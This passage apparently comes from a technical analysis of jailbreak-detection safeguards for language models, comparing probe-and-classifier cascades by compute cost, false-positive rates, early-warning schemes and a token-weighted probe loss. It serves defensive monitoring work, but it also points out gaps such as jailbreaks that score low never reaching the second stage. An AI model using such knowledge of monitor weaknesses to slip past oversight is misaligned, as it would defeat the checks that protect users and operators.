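The formula for average compute explains most of the last step. In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the large classifier's compute. In the second, the probe used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for an average of 0.055. The ratio of the two averages is about 8, which matches the reported reduction. A newer classifier model and better engineering, both unrelated to the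 cascade, also contributed a factor of 3 to the full 40-fold saving over the exchange classifier.

These figures show that a cascade can add little computation and few false alarms on real traffic. However, the claim that the last system is also the most robust rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, testers would have been expected to find between one and two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The refusal rate of 0.05% can't be compared directly with the hierarchical detector's FPR of 2.8%, because Anthropic's system covers a narrow range of subjects that few users ask about, while the hierarchical detector has to recognise jailbreaks on any subject.

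Cascades differ in which cases they send to the second stage. Anthropic's probe escalates high-scoring cases, so a jailbreak that scores low never gets there. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a fast filter for subjects such as biology. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so their probe allows low-scoring cases, flags high-scoring ones, and sends those in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. Another version outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has used the findings in deploying probes for Gemini.

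McKenzie and colleagues also send uncertain cases to a more compute-intensive model, but they choose the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. This works in their tests because half of the conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. In traffic with one attack per thousand conversations, the median conversation is plainly harmless. The same rule would therefore send ordinary chats to the compute-intensive model and leave the uncertain ones to the probe.

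The hierarchical detector could screen conversations for a model such as Claude Opus 4.7, passing on about 29,000 of the million. If Opus had the same error rates on these as on the full test, the cascade would catch 721 attacks and raise about 1,600 false alarms, for a precision of 31%. This is probably too optimistic, because a harmless conversation that misleads one detector is more likely to mislead another. If Opus wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless conversations it received, precision would be about 9%. Opus would also miss 200 of the attacks that the first stage caught, so an operator may prefer to use it to rank the alarms for human review.

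### Warning during the conversation

Hu and colleagues define early warning but never test it, and their false positive rate (FPR) of 2.8% is for one verdict per conversation. If the detector gave a verdict after each of 12 user messages and one alarm was enough to flag the conversation, the FPR would be 29% with independent errors. The real figure should be lower because successive prefixes share most of their text, but it can't be lower than the FPR of the final verdict alone. JDPI's 22% FPR under the same one-alarm rule, even with the full history, suggests that the increase could be large.

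Training for early warning is also harder. The label describes the whole conversation, while the first half of a jailbreak may be identical to a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues explain the problem with two texts that share a harmless opening. If only one of them later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Their solution for probes is to weight the loss at each token by the score itself:

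$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average logit over the last 16 tokens, $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, and BCE is the cross-entropy loss. If three positions in a harmful text have logits of −3, −3 and 2, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. Therefore, the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless text, a single confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, which is appropriate when one alarm is enough to stop a reply. A hierarchical detector could use the same loss over turns, with one score for each prefix.

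A system can respond to an early alarm without ending the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest restricting the assistant's access to sensitive databases or asking for human approval as the risk score rises. These measures inconvenience a harmless user less than a refusal does, so an operator could apply them at a lower threshold.

These results don't show how Hu and colleagues' detector would perform against attackers who adapt to it. The researchers leave that question to future work.

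### What the length limits save

The limits of 24 turns and 256 tokens per turn cap the computation needed for each verdict, regardless of conversation length. The 24-turn limit should hurt detection less in live use than in an audit, because a live detector scores the conversation while an early harmful reply is still in the window. Live scoring doesn't help when the relevant turns span more than 24 turns, because no window contains them all.

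Raising the limit on each turn to 512 tokens would take about 5% more computation per token, and a little over twice as much for a turn that uses all 512. Short messages would need no extra computation if the software stopped padding them. If an operator's assistant writes long replies, raising this limit may be a better use of computation than a window of more turns, since most conversations in the test have far fewer than 24 turns.
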